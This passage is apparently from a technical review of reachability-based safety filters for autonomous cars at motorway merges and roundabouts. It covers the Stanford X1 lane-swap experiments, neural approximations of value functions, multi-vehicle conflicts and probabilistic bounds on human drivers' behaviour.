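The solver divides each state variable into steps and computes the value at every combination. Leung and colleagues used 13 steps for the distance along the road (from 15 metres behind the autonomous car to 15 metres ahead), 13 for the sideways distance, and nine for each of the other five variables. The resulting grid has almost ten million points, and solving it took about 70 hours on an eight-core desktop processor. Because they gave the two cars equal limits in steady driving, the same table works for any horizon.

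While driving, the car measures its relative state and interpolates between the surrounding grid points to get the value and its slopes. This is quick enough to repeat 100 times a second. A single lookup accounts for anything the human driver could do within the limits at any moment.

The grid is coarse, with neighbouring points 2.5 metres apart along the road and about 1.4 m/s apart in speed. It covers speeds only from 1 to 12 m/s, well below those at most motorway merges. Covering 75 metres in each direction and speeds up to about 30 m/s at the same spacing would require some 30 times as many points, which would take almost three months to compute at the same computing time per point.

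### Two ways to act on the value

A safety filter is a layer that passes a planner's commands through when they are provably safe and changes them when they are not. The simplest filter based on the value function does nothing until the value falls to a small buffer ε, and then switches to the best avoidance action:

u_A* = the u_A that gives max over u_A, min over u_H of ∇V · f

The best action is often an extreme one, such as full steering. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) points out that switching between extremes is often jerky and sensitive to small errors in the value function or its gradient.

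Leung and colleagues use the same table in a less intrusive way. Below the buffer, their filter only forbids actions that would let the value fall:

U(z) = { u_A : min over u_H of ∇V · f(z, u_A, u_H) ≥ 0 }

The car then takes the permitted action that best follows the planner's path, which is called least-interference control. For example, the car can keep nudging towards a gap if nudging doesn't lower the value.

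The amount of freedom depends on the situation. In the lead-car example, anything less than full braking lets the value fall if the lead driver brakes fully, so the rule fixes the pedal and leaves only the steering free. A softer rule lets the value fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) use such a rule in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*:

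min over u_H of ∇V · f + kV ≥ 0

where k is a constant that the designer chooses. With k = 1 per second and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the autonomous car in the example doesn't have to brake at all when the value is 16 metres. It has to brake at 5 m/s² when the value is 6 metres, and at 7.5 m/s² when it is 1 metre. The car starts to slow down earlier and does not suddenly have to brake fully at the boundary.

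### The lane-swapping experiments

Leung and colleagues tested their filter on X1, a full-size experimental car at Stanford University with electronically controlled steering, drive and brakes. They first reported the work in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018) and extended it a year later. In the test, two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a limited distance, as when one car joins a motorway while another leaves it. A planner predicts what the human driver will do and proposes a new path about three times a second. A tracking controller follows that path, updating its commands 100 times a second, and applies the safety rule to the next 30 milliseconds.

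For safety, the human-driven car was at first virtual. A person drove it with a joystick, and X1 knew its exact position and speed. The researchers slowed the task from motorway speed, about 28 m/s, to about 8 m/s. The person could drive carelessly and swerved blindly into X1's path.

One study compared three controllers: one that only tracked the planner's path, one that switched to the best avoidance action, and one that used least-interference control with a buffer of 0.05 metres. The tracking-only controller did not react when the human-driven car moved across. The switching controller swerved far out of its lane. The least-interference controller also swerved and braked, but usually much less.

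To compare the controllers over several runs, Leung and colleagues defined scores for safety and efficiency. Total safety adds up the value over time while it is below zero, so a value of −0.3 metres that lasts 0.2 seconds contributes −0.06. Worst-case safety is the lowest value in the run. Average efficiency is one minus the average magnitude of acceleration divided by g, so a car that averages 3 m/s² scores about 0.69. Worst-case efficiency uses the highest acceleration instead.

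On both pairs of scores, the switching controller was the safest and the least efficient, because it often braked hard and swerved sharply. The tracking-only controller was the most efficient, but its safety was lower and varied a lot from run to run. The least-interference controller was almost as safe as the switching one and almost as efficient as the tracking-only one. However, the safety scores come from the same table that the two filters use, so any error in the table also affects the scores.

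In a simulation, the researchers also replaced the value function with a single prediction that the human-driven car would keep its current speed and heading. When the human-driven car curved into the other lane, the autonomous car reacted too late and the two collided. With the least-interference filter, the autonomous car avoided the collision.

In some of the faster runs, the least-interference controller took X1 out of its lane, so the researchers simulated a wall at the edge of the road. When they treated the wall as a second opponent with its own value function, the filter intervened only at the last moment, and the car braked almost to a standstill. The car steered back smoothly when they instead gave the tracking controller the wall's position as a limit on the whole planned path. The fixed end of an acceleration lane poses the same problem, and a path limit would probably work there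 too.

Finally, they replaced the virtual car with a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, which X1 had to track with its laser scanners. At about 4 m/s, the small car nudged into X1's path and X1 swerved gently to avoid it. These runs show that the method can cope with some measurement error, but they did not test it with two full-size cars at motorway speed.

### Why the value fell below zero

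In theory, if the value starts above zero and the autonomous car acts correctly, no driver within the assumed limits can push it below zero. Yet the value dipped below zero in both experiments and simulations, even with the switching controller. In one run it fell from about 0.5 to about −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. At −0.3, a driver making the worst-case moves could have forced an overlap of 30 centimetres. The careless human drivers did not do this, and X1 avoided a collision.

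Leung and colleagues trace the problem to their model of the autonomous car. To keep the number of states down, they assumed that its steering can jump to any angle at once. X1 needs about two seconds to turn its steering from one limit to the other, and so about one second from straight ahead to full lock. At 8 m/s, the car travels 8 metres in that second. The table therefore contains swerves that the real car can't make. (The 2018 report gives one second for the full range, and 16 hours rather than 70 for computing the table.)

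A buffer large enough to give the steering time to catch up would have to be more than 0.5 metres. The value is already about 0.5 when the two cars start side by side, so the filter would push X1 out of its lane before it could begin to swap. Even with a buffer of 0.05, the human-driven car could make X1 swerve just by driving slightly off centre in its own lane. The model also causes this swerving, because it lets the human-driven car change the curve of its path instantly. It is therefore too optimistic about the autonomous car and too pessimistic about the human-driven one.

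The direct remedy is to add the autonomous car's steering angle and the human-driven car's turning rate to the state. With nine steps for each, the grid would have 81 times as many points, and the computation would take about eight months at the same speed. The coarse grid may also have contributed to the error, and a finer one would increase the computing time further.

Leung and colleagues also suggest changing what negative values mean, since absolute safety is often impossible on a crowded road. If these values measured collision energy instead of the depth of the overlap, a car that could no longer rule out a crash would at least steer towards a slower or more glancing one.

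### Replacing the grid with a neural network

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of states, and Leung and colleagues describe the computation as notoriously demanding beyond five states. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training needs no examples of correct values. The program picks random states, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The amount of computation depends on how complicated the set's shape is rather than directly on the number of states. They demonstrated the method on a collision problem with several vehicles and nine states, and on a narrow-passage problem with ten.

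*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions for test problems with up to 80 states, and also applies its method to small racing cars. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to approximate the value function for a car in an emergency manoeuvre. Accuracy on test problems does not prove safety, because if a neural network overestimates the value in even one region, a possible collision there can go undetected.

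DeepReach's training treats errors in both directions alike, although only values that are too high are dangerous. Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach's value was too high at about half of all states in a six-state test. Their method, ConDR, trains the network to stay on the safe side. It builds the value as

V_net(τ, z) = g(z) − τ · (a positive number from the network)

so the value can never exceed the present gap. The training then penalises the network wherever ∂V/∂τ − H is greater than −m, where m is a small safety margin. On its own, this penalty taught the network to label every state unsafe. A further penalty therefore requires the value to be as high as the rules allow.

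Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this stricter problem is never higher than the true value and never more than mτ below it. The trained network only approximates that solution, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The table shows how often vehicles still collided when each network served as a safety filter.

| Problem | States | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
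| Two aircraft, one chasing | 3 | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| The same, in map coordinates | 6 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three cooperating vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Drone near a pillar | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The aircraft runs all started from states that an exact grid solution had shown to be safe, and the chasing aircraft followed a learned worst-case strategy, so a perfect filter would have had no collisions in those two rows. ConDR's collision rate rose from 0.4 percent in the three-state problem to 7.8 percent in the six-state problem, which is the same game without relative coordinates. The other two problems are too large for an exact solution, so some of those runs may have started in states from which a collision was unavoidable.

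The alternative is to bound a network's error after training and enlarge the unsafe set by that amount. If ∂V/∂τ − H is at most d everywhere, and the value never exceeds the present gap, the true unsafe set lies inside the states where the network's value is at most dT, with T the horizon. It is difficult to establish that the first condition holds everywhere. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) introduced such a correction for DeepReach, with a version for general systems that holds only with a stated probability. Givens and colleagues checked 200,000 random points. This supports a bound that holds on 99 percent of the states with 99.9 percent confidence, but a human driver may take the car into the remaining one percent.

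A bound that holds everywhere is possible for very small networks. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to search the whole range of states for a point where the error exceeds a limit. If the solver finds one, the network is retrained around that point and the search is repeated. If no such point exists, the limit is proved. The paper demonstrates this on a point moving along a line, with two states and a network of 16 neurons. The tightest limit proved took the solver about 92 minutes. ConDR's networks have three layers of 512 neurons each, and Solanki and colleagues note that the solver limits how large a network can be. As of late 2026, a seven-state model of two cars can have a grid solution with discretisation errors or a neural solution with a bound that is only probable.

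ConDR's margin can also allow for some error in the model of the cars. If the error changes H by no more than m, a network that meets the stricter condition everywhere still gives a safe set. In the aircraft tests, the chasing aircraft was faster and the other slower than the filter assumed. Collisions stayed about as rare as before until the fractional speed error reached roughly m, and then increased.

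That would not have solved the problem in the Stanford experiment. The value there fell by 0.8 metres in a few tenths of a second, which is at least 2 metres per second if the fall took no more than 0.4 seconds. A margin that large could lower the value by up to 6 metres over a three-second horizon. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are about 1.5 metres apart, so the filter might never let them drive next to each other.

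### A lead car and a rear car at once

A merging car has to avoid at least two others, and being able to avoid each one separately is not enough. Suppose the autonomous car has just merged, with 5 metres of free space in front and 5 behind, and all three cars are doing 25 m/s. The lead car can brake at up to 6 m/s² and the autonomous car at up to 8. The rear car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and the autonomous car at up to 3. The autonomous car can therefore always keep its distance from either car considered alone, and each pair has a value of 5 metres.

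Now suppose the lead driver brakes fully and the rear driver accelerates fully. The space between their cars shrinks by 4t² metres in t seconds, so the 10 spare metres are gone after 1.6 seconds. Unless the autonomous car can steer out of the lane, it hits the lead car or the rear car hits it. The 2018 report suggests handling several cars by taking the smallest of the pairwise values. Here that value is 5 metres, which does not indicate the danger.

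Solving the game for all three cars together would remove the problem. In the Stanford model, a second human-driven car would add four states (two for position, one for heading and one for speed) and multiply the number of grid points by 13,689. At the same computing speed, solving the game would take about 109 years.

In *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020) keep the pairwise tables and combine the rules that follow from them. When several cars are close, the filter looks for an action that keeps the value from falling for all of them. If there is none, it relaxes all the rules and picks the action that breaks them least. This is reasonable but no longer guarantees safety, so they also add the smallest pairwise value to the planner's goals, which makes the planner try to avoid situations where no action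 satisfies every rule.

The tests used simulated motorway traffic with 100 other cars, with 20 runs of 30 seconds for each combination. The third column of the table gives the share of time during which the time to collision was at least three seconds.

| Planner | Safety filter | Three seconds or more | Mean speed | Mean acceleration | Time filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 50.2% | 28.1 m/s | 0.4 m/s² | 0% |
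| Ordinary | Switching | 99.6% | 21.1 m/s | 5.9 m/s² | 51.7% |
| Ordinary | Least interference | 99.9% | 21.0 m/s | 3.5 m/s² | 63.2% |
| Includes the value | None | 95.6% | 22.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s² | 0% |
| Includes the value | Switching | 100% | 21.9 m/s | 1.3 m/s² | 9.5% |
| Includes the value | Least interference | 99.9% | 22.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s² | 18.1% |

Giving the planner the value smoothed the ride more than the choice of filter did, because the car got into fewer situations that needed correcting. Least-interference control intervened more often than switching but changed the car's motion less. The researchers had set the ordinary planner to drive aggressively, but the simulated traffic followed standard formulas for ordinary driving, so the simulation included no drivers trying to trap the car.

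Choi and colleagues address the combined problem. A "leaky corner" is a state in which each pair is safe but the group is not, and finding these states without solving the whole game is still an open problem. In one of their simulations, three air taxis start with every pair in a safe state but end up closer than the required distance, even though all three try to avoid each other.

Their remedy is to keep a vehicle from having to deal with two others at once. They use the worst-case value function to compute a conflict range, the distance beyond which a vehicle can escape another no matter what the other does. The range is about 1,400 metres for air taxis that must stay 670 metres apart. They prove that a vehicle can remain safe if each pair could avoid a collision by cooperating and at most one other vehicle is inside the range. A learned planner tries to maintain this condition, and a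 safety filter deals with the most urgent neighbour.

The proof assumes that the other vehicles also act to avoid collisions, which software can ensure for a fleet of air taxis but not for human drivers. In the example with 5 metres in front and behind, the condition holds because the autonomous car could escape either driver alone, but it is still trapped if both drivers work against it. The proof covers only one vehicle's own conflicts, so two of its neighbours may still conflict with each other. *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering for Safe, Fair, and Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) similarly adds a second layer to collision avoidance, with a value function for the time each vehicle needs to reach a shared corridor.

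*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) confirms that pairwise solutions remain a limitation because they do not directly represent a whole scene's layout. Neural networks can learn the joint game, as ConDR's three-vehicle test shows, but the vehicles in that test collided in 4.2 percent of runs even though they were cooperating. The simpler lane-by-lane checks have an advantage in a merge because they can test both neighbours' worst actions together.

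## Narrowing what the human driver is assumed to do

Worst-case sets are large because they allow for drivers who brake or accelerate as hard as their cars can. Few people drive like that at a merge, so the obvious way to shrink the sets is to assume a smaller control bound. Traffic rules already narrow the bound by excluding some illegal actions. Other methods rely on recorded driving, a trained model's predictions, or what the driver alongside has done in the last few seconds.

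A smaller bound shrinks the forward reachable set because any motion it allows was also possible under the larger bound. In the earlier example with a lead car and a rear car travelling at 25 m/s, an autonomous car that took three seconds to enter the lane needed a gap of 50 metres. If neither driver brakes or accelerates at more than 1.5 m/s², 18 metres is enough.

The backward set shrinks too. At each step, the solver takes the minimum over the human driver's actions, and a minimum over fewer actions can't be lower. The value of each state therefore stays the same or rises, and fewer states have a value of zero or less. In the earlier lead-car example, the autonomous car can brake at 8 m/s². If the lead driver brakes at no more than b, the value is

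V = x − w² / (2(8 − b))

where x is the gap and w the closing speed. With a gap of 3 metres and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the value is −1 metre if b is 6 m/s² and 1.4 metres if b is 3 m/s².

The proof still holds, but under a stronger assumption. If the lead driver brakes at 6 m/s², the 3-metre gap is as dangerous as before, while the filter reads 1.4. The usefulness of a narrowed set depends on how likely the driver is to stay within the bound, and on who worked out that likelihood and how.

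### Bounds from recorded driving

The simplest method is to record many drivers and use their hardest braking and acceleration as the bounds. Suppose engineers record how hard each of 999 drivers brakes in the same situation. If the next driver comes from the same population, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the one who brakes hardest, so the new driver has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding the braking bound. The acceleration bound adds a similar chance of being exceeded, and a merging car's safety depends on both the lead driver and the rear driver.

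This calculation doesn't show how far an unusual driver will exceed the bound. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergencies, so a driver who exceeds the recorded maximum may exceed it by a lot. Safety is guaranteed if drivers stay within the bounds, and it is probable for new drivers as long as they are similar to the recorded ones.

### One bound for each manoeuvre

A single bound on what a human driver might do has to cover left turns, right turns and braking at once, although a driver turning left is unlikely to turn right a moment later. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a separate bound for each of six manoeuvres: slowing down, holding steady, speeding up, turning left, turning right and driving round a roundabout.

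Li and colleagues ran a predictor trained on recorded traffic on a T-junction and a roundabout, and collected about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turning rate from its forecasts. A clustering program sorted the pairs into the six manoeuvres. The bound for each manoeuvre is the smallest rectangle that contains its pairs. They then solved the game between the two cars once for each rectangle, and once more with the car's physical limits for drivers who fit none of the six. Each solution takes hours, but all were computed in advance. On the road, the program only has to forecast the other car's path, decide which manoeuvre it belongs to, and look up the value in the matching table.

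They put the probability that the filter keeps the car safe at

p = p_predict × p_mode

where p_predict is the predictor's probability for the forecast path and p_mode is the probability that this path belongs to the chosen manoeuvre. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the car is safe with a probability of 0.72. Neither number is a measured frequency. The first comes from a learned model, and the second from a formula that uses distances to the edges of the rectangles. The bounds also come from forecasts rather than from the recordings themselves, so a predictor that smooths out sharp braking would make them too narrow.

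In the simulations, two cars met on crossing paths in six situations, with 10 or 20 starting positions for each. Li and colleagues counted 32 approaches to within half a metre without a filter, one with the worst-case filter and two with the manoeuvre-based filter. In five of the six situations, the manoeuvre-based filter kept the car closer to its planned path on average than the worst-case filter did. In one roundabout situation, the largest deviation fell from 16.6 to 7.2 metres. In the sixth situation, the autonomous car reached the kerb while avoiding the other car, and a second filter for kerbs took over and drove it further off course.

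The human-driven car in these simulations followed the forecast exactly, so the results show how much smoother the ride becomes when the program predicts the human driver's manoeuvre correctly, but not what happens when it predicts the wrong one. For example, a rear driver expected to hold a steady speed might accelerate to close the gap.

### A belief about whether the driver will yield

The forecasts in that method don't account for what the autonomous car does, although a rear driver may slow down because it is moving across. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of whether the other driver is willing to give way. Its method has four steps.

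1. **Predicted path.** A trained predictor forecasts the most likely path of the human-driven car. The method assumes that the driver stays on this path and reacts only by accelerating or braking. A margin based on the predictor's past errors allows for small deviations.
2. **Leader or follower.** The program considers 200 ways in which the driver could vary the car's acceleration over the next two seconds. It computes how likely each is if the driver is a follower, who adapts to the autonomous car's plan, and if the driver is a leader, who expects the autonomous car to adapt.
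3. **Bayesian update.** The program compares the driver's actual acceleration over the last two seconds with the 200 profiles, finds the closest, and shifts its belief towards the role that made this profile more likely.
4. **Union of stored sets.** Each profile has its own backward reachable set, computed in advance. The program ranks the profiles by probability and combines their sets, starting with the most likely, until the profiles cover 90 percent of the probability.

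In the second step, the probability of a profile π is proportional to exp(βQ(π)). Q(π) is the driver's total reward over the next two seconds, using a reward function estimated from human driving. The constant β sets how reliably the driver picks the best option. Q is calculated assuming that the autonomous car carries out its current plan if the driver is a follower, or makes its best response to π if the driver is a leader.

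The third step uses Bayes' rule. If θ is the role and ξ the observed acceleration,

new belief in θ ∝ P(ξ | θ) × old belief in θ

The following table illustrates steps three and four with invented numbers and only four profiles. The belief starts at one half for each role. The driver of the rear car then brakes gently, which is eight times as likely for a follower (40 percent) as for a leader (5 percent), so the belief that the driver is a follower rises to eight ninths.

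| Rear driver's next action | If follower | If leader | Overall, before observing | Overall, after observing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes firmly | 45% | 2% | 23.5% | 40.2% |
| Brakes gently | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 36.1% |
| Holds speed | 13% | 43% | 28.0% | 16.3% |
| Accelerates | 2% | 50% | 26.0% | 7.3% |

Before the observation, the program needs all four sets to reach 90 percent. Afterwards the first three cover 92.7 percent, so the program leaves out the set for a driver who accelerates. Yet a car merging in front of the rear car most needs protection from that acceleration, which still has a 7 percent chance under the model.

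The union can also leave out dangerous states, because each stored set assumes that the driver keeps to one profile's bound. A driver who brakes and then accelerates may be able to force a collision from a state outside both sets. Tian and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed paths and a fixed list of profiles may make the estimated bound less accurate. The remaining guarantee depends on a learned model at every step. The predictor has to get the path right, the reward function has to describe the driver, and the 90 percent figure comes from the model itself.

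### The test on fifteen safe encounters

Tian and colleagues tested the method on 15 recorded encounters between two cars at a roundabout without traffic signals, all of which had ended safely. In each, they treated one car as autonomous and replayed both drivers' original actions. If the other car entered the backward reachable set, the program flagged the encounter as unsafe and the safety controller took over.

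| Backward reachable set | Encounters flagged |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 15 of 15 |
| Based on the predicted manoeuvre | 9 of 15 |
| With the belief about yielding | 4 of 15 |

In one encounter, the other driver gave way and stopped 6 metres from the autonomous car. The worst-case set and the prediction-based set both made the autonomous car stop too, but the new method detected that the driver was yielding and let the car continue. In the four encounters the new method did flag, the shortest time to collision averaged 2.4 seconds, slightly above the usual 2-second threshold for a dangerous encounter.

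All 15 encounters ended safely, so every flag was an unnecessary intervention, or false alarm. The worst-case set flagged 100 percent of the encounters, the prediction-based set 60 percent and the new set 27 percent. The worst-case set's flags were still correct by its own definition, because the other driver could have forced a collision in every case.

The test can't show whether a method still catches real dangers, because the data contain no dangerous encounters. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 0 out of 15, the best possible result, but would miss every crash. Tian and colleagues conclude that their method is less cautious without losing its ability to verify safety, but the data support only the claim that it is less cautious.

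Testing whether the method catches dangers would take many recorded crashes and near-misses, or many simulated drivers who suddenly stop yielding. Even if a method caught every danger in 300 such encounters, it could still miss about one in 100. Fifteen encounters at one roundabout are also a small sample for comparing false alarms. Tian and colleagues call the result preliminary and say the method needs testing in more traffic situations.

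### Widening the bound when the driver stops fitting the model

A distracted driver is neither a leader nor a follower, so a program that considers only those two roles will misclassify one. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, address this by estimating β as well as the role. They treat β as a measure of how well the model fits the driver, and allow it to be 0.1, 1 or 20.

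Suppose one action gives the driver one more unit of reward than another. In the model, the better action is about 485 million times as likely as the worse one when β = 20, 2.7 times as likely when β = 1, and only 1.1 times as likely when β = 0.1. If the driver takes the worse action, the belief moves away from β = 20 almost at once. When β = 0.1, nearly every action is about equally likely, whichever role the driver has.

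The program then drops every possible two-second trajectory whose probability is below 0.001. The lowest and highest accelerations and turning rates in the remaining trajectories become the new control bound, and the program looks up the matching backward set in a stored collection. The bound is narrow if the driver fits the model, but close to the physical limits otherwise.

The simulations used three kinds of driver: one who fits the model, one who follows it imperfectly, and a distracted one who ignores the autonomous car and holds the controls constant. Each figure is the share of time the safety controller was in control, averaged over 20 encounters.

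| Scenario | Driver | Worst-case set | Confidence-aware set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging into a roundabout | Fits the model | 23.3% | 4.7% |
| | Follows it imperfectly | 29.8% | 7.3% |
| | Distracted | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| Motorway lane change | Fits the model | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| | Follows it imperfectly | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| | Distracted | 64.8% | 62.3% |

There were no collisions with either set. When the researchers removed the estimate of β and kept only the roles, the autonomous car collided with the distracted driver in 25 percent of the roundabout encounters. When they kept β but used a model in which drivers ignore the autonomous car, there were no collisions. But the safety controller took over 24.7 percent of the time even with a driver who was willing to yield, which is no better than with the worst-case set.

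The 25 percent is the most useful number here because it comes from a test that includes real danger. The test shows that a narrowed set can fail badly when its model of the driver is wrong, and that checking the model against the driver's behaviour can repair this. The repair is less certain than the zeros suggest, because with no collisions in 20 encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The distracted driver also behaved the same way from the start, which gave the program time to notice.

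A driver who cooperates at first and then stops cooperating is harder to handle. Suppose the autonomous car has merged 5 metres ahead of a rear driver who has been easing off, with both cars at 25 m/s. The driver then accelerates at 3 m/s², and the program takes one second to widen the bound and respond. By then the gap is 3.5 metres and the rear car is closing at 3 m/s. If the autonomous car can also accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², it can't reduce the closing speed, and the rear car reaches it 1.2 seconds later unless one of them moves aside or the rear driver eases off again. An immediate response would have kept the gap at 5 metres. The guarantee holds while the driver stays within the current bound, but the bound depends on a model whose mistakes show up only after the driver has acted.

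The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters. For comparison, they computed a hindsight set using only the range of controls the driver actually used in the next two seconds. Their method produced smaller sets and fewer flags than the worst case, but its sets were still larger than the hindsight sets. Real drivers entered even the hindsight sets. People regularly drive in positions where another driver could cause a collision with ordinary actions, and they rely on that driver not to. Narrowing the bound therefore can't remove all the caution, because some of it comes from treating the driver as an opponent.

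### Sets learned while driving

Two methods from 2025 use no model of what drivers want. They watch one car's accelerations and build a forward reachable set from those.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a very small bound on the human driver's acceleration, 0.2 m/s² lengthwise and 0.1 m/s² sideways, and represents it as an ellipse of possible accelerations. When an observed acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the program replaces it with the smallest ellipse that contains both the old one and the new observation. The ellipse never shrinks, so a driver who has braked hard once gets more room from then on.

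The bound strongly affects the size of the reachable set. Over the planner's four-second horizon, a bound of 0.2 m/s² lets a car end up as much as 1.6 metres ahead of or behind its expected position, while a bound of 3 m/s² allows up to 24 metres.

The planner computes two trajectories at once. The first assumes that the other cars hold their speed and direction. The second, the contingency, stays out of their learned reachable sets. The two must be identical for the first 0.4 seconds, so the car can follow the first, more efficient trajectory and still switch to the contingency. The contingency resembles a fail-safe trajectory, except that the planner checks it against what the driver has done rather than what the driver could do.

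Yang and colleagues tested the planner on a cut-in from recorded American motorway traffic. A car moved one lane to the right, paused, and then moved across again just as the autonomous car approached at 20 m/s. They ran the test three times from each of 11 starting distances, with simulated sensor noise.

| Planner | Collisions | Smallest distance | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sets with contingency | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.31 m/s |
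| Same planner, worst-case sets (3 m/s²) | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.75 m/s |
| Same planner, no reachable sets | 27.3% | 0.31 m | 19.86 m/s |
| Earlier planner, constant-speed prediction | 18.2% | 0.35 m | 20.21 m/s |
| Earlier planner, learned sets, no contingency | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.28 m/s |

The new planner had no collisions and was almost as fast as the two that crashed. Learned sets alone don't explain the speed, since the earlier planner (last row) updated its sets by the same rule but required a single trajectory to avoid them, and it was slower than the worst-case version. Much of the gain seems to come from having two trajectories.

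The planner also ran on robot cars a tenth of full size. One robot tried to overtake another at 3 m/s while the second drifted into its path, steadily in one test and erratically in the other. The learned set grew quickly around the erratic robot, so the overtaking robot left more room. The set stayed small around the steady robot, which allowed a tighter pass. Planning took 34 milliseconds on average in the simulations, fast enough for the car's 80-millisecond steps.

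Yang and colleagues prove that a safe trajectory continues to exist as long as the driver stays inside the learned ellipse. In normal driving, the proof requires the time between two updates to be longer than the planning horizon, here four seconds. An abrupt cut-in is likely to trigger an update, so the proof probably doesn't cover the seconds that the experiment tests. Yang and colleagues state that the guarantee is conditional on the learned sets, and that designers can restore the worst-case guarantee by including the worst-case accelerations from the start, but that brings back the large sets.

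The second method, from *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes*, discards old observations. At each step, a filter estimates the other car's acceleration and the curvature of its path from noisy measurements of position and speed. The program encloses the last five estimates, which cover one second, in a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments together. In two dimensions, three segments make a hexagon with parallel opposite sides. Zonotopes are convenient because the computer can carry them forward in time by transforming each segment separately. The program adds two short segments as a safety margin, then computes where the car could be at each of the next ten steps, up to two seconds ahead.

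The set shrinks while a manoeuvre continues and grows when the driver starts another. The test was a 30-second drive by one simulated car, with 150 predictions of ten sets each. One second ahead, 91 percent of the sets were still correct, but after two seconds, which is less time than a lane change takes, the car was outside the set in 35 of the 150 predictions.

The test included no autonomous car, so it can't show whether any of the errors would have led to a collision. The adaptive sets are much smaller than a fixed set covering everything the simulated car did during the drive. Human drivers may be harder to predict than this simulated one, because those in the linked-simulator experiment changed their acceleration abruptly, and the last second of driving gives no sign of a change that is about to happen. The adaptive sets are predictions that update quickly, but they aren't guaranteed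 to contain everything a driver could physically do, and their success rates describe only one simulated driver.

### Bounds that hold with a chosen probability

If only a very wide bound can be certain, designers can use a narrower one and choose how often they accept it being wrong. The main tool for this is conformal prediction, which measures a predictor's past errors and adds a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of them. It works with any predictor because a less accurate one gets a larger margin.

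Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, apply it to the distance between the autonomous car and everything around it, instead of to the human driver's controls. They used 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and set aside 150 of them for calibration:

1. For each calibration drive, let the planner choose a four-second trajectory and predict its smallest clearance to other road users.
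2. Look up what the other road users did in the recording and compute the actual clearance.
3. Subtract the actual clearance from the predicted one. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the 150 results and take the 136th smallest, q.
5. On a new drive, subtract q from the predicted clearance. If the answer is zero or more, the trajectory gets a certificate.

The reasoning is the same as for the hardest of 1,000 brakers. If the new drive comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 151, so the chance that it is no larger than the 136th is at least 136/151, just over 90 percent. The calculation includes the planner's choice of trajectory, which matters because a planner that picks the best-looking option tends to pick one whose safety it has overestimated.

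With a single forecast, the margin q was 1.43 metres and 68.7 percent of test trajectories received a certificate. When Chang and Ahmed instead based the prediction on the average of the worst 10 percent of sampled futures, q fell to 0.03 metres and 87.3 percent received a certificate. The promised clearance held in 93.3 to 96.7 percent of the 150 test drives, depending on the prediction used, against a target of 90 percent. With a target of 95 percent, the single forecast needed a margin of 3.66 metres and only 40.7 percent of trajectories received a certificate.

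A probability of 90 percent is far too low for a motorway merge. In three of the 150 test drives, a certified trajectory based on the worst 10 percent of futures still overlapped another road user in the recording. The guarantee also applies to all drives taken together, not to merges specifically. If merges made up 5 percent of drives, the clearance could fail at every merge and still hold in 95 percent of drives. Calibrating on merges alone would solve that, but a much higher target would require many recorded merges, at least 999 for 99.9 percent.

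Coverage reaches 90 percent only on average over many calibration samples. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that the true coverage varies from one sample to another. With 150 drives, it is typically within two or three percentage points of 90. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set can contain the next case with the chosen probability and still be far from the full reachable set, so a set that covers 95 percent of drivers can leave out every driver who swerves.

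Chang and Ahmed also tried a version of their clearance check in a closed-loop simulation, where the car's choices affect what happens next. The check replaced the planner's trajectory in 6.8 percent of steps but did not change the collision figures. This version had no calibrated margin, and they claim no guarantee for it. In the recordings, the other drivers had reacted to the car's actual trajectory, not the one under test.

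Chance constraints are an older way of choosing a probability. Instead of measuring errors, the designer assumes a distribution for them. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2021), in *Probabilistic Safety-Assured Adaptive Merging Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply this to an on-ramp, with the autonomous car on the main road and the human-driven car on the ramp. They use h, the squared distance between the cars minus the square of a minimum distance, and require

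P(ḣ + αh ≥ 0) ≥ 0.99

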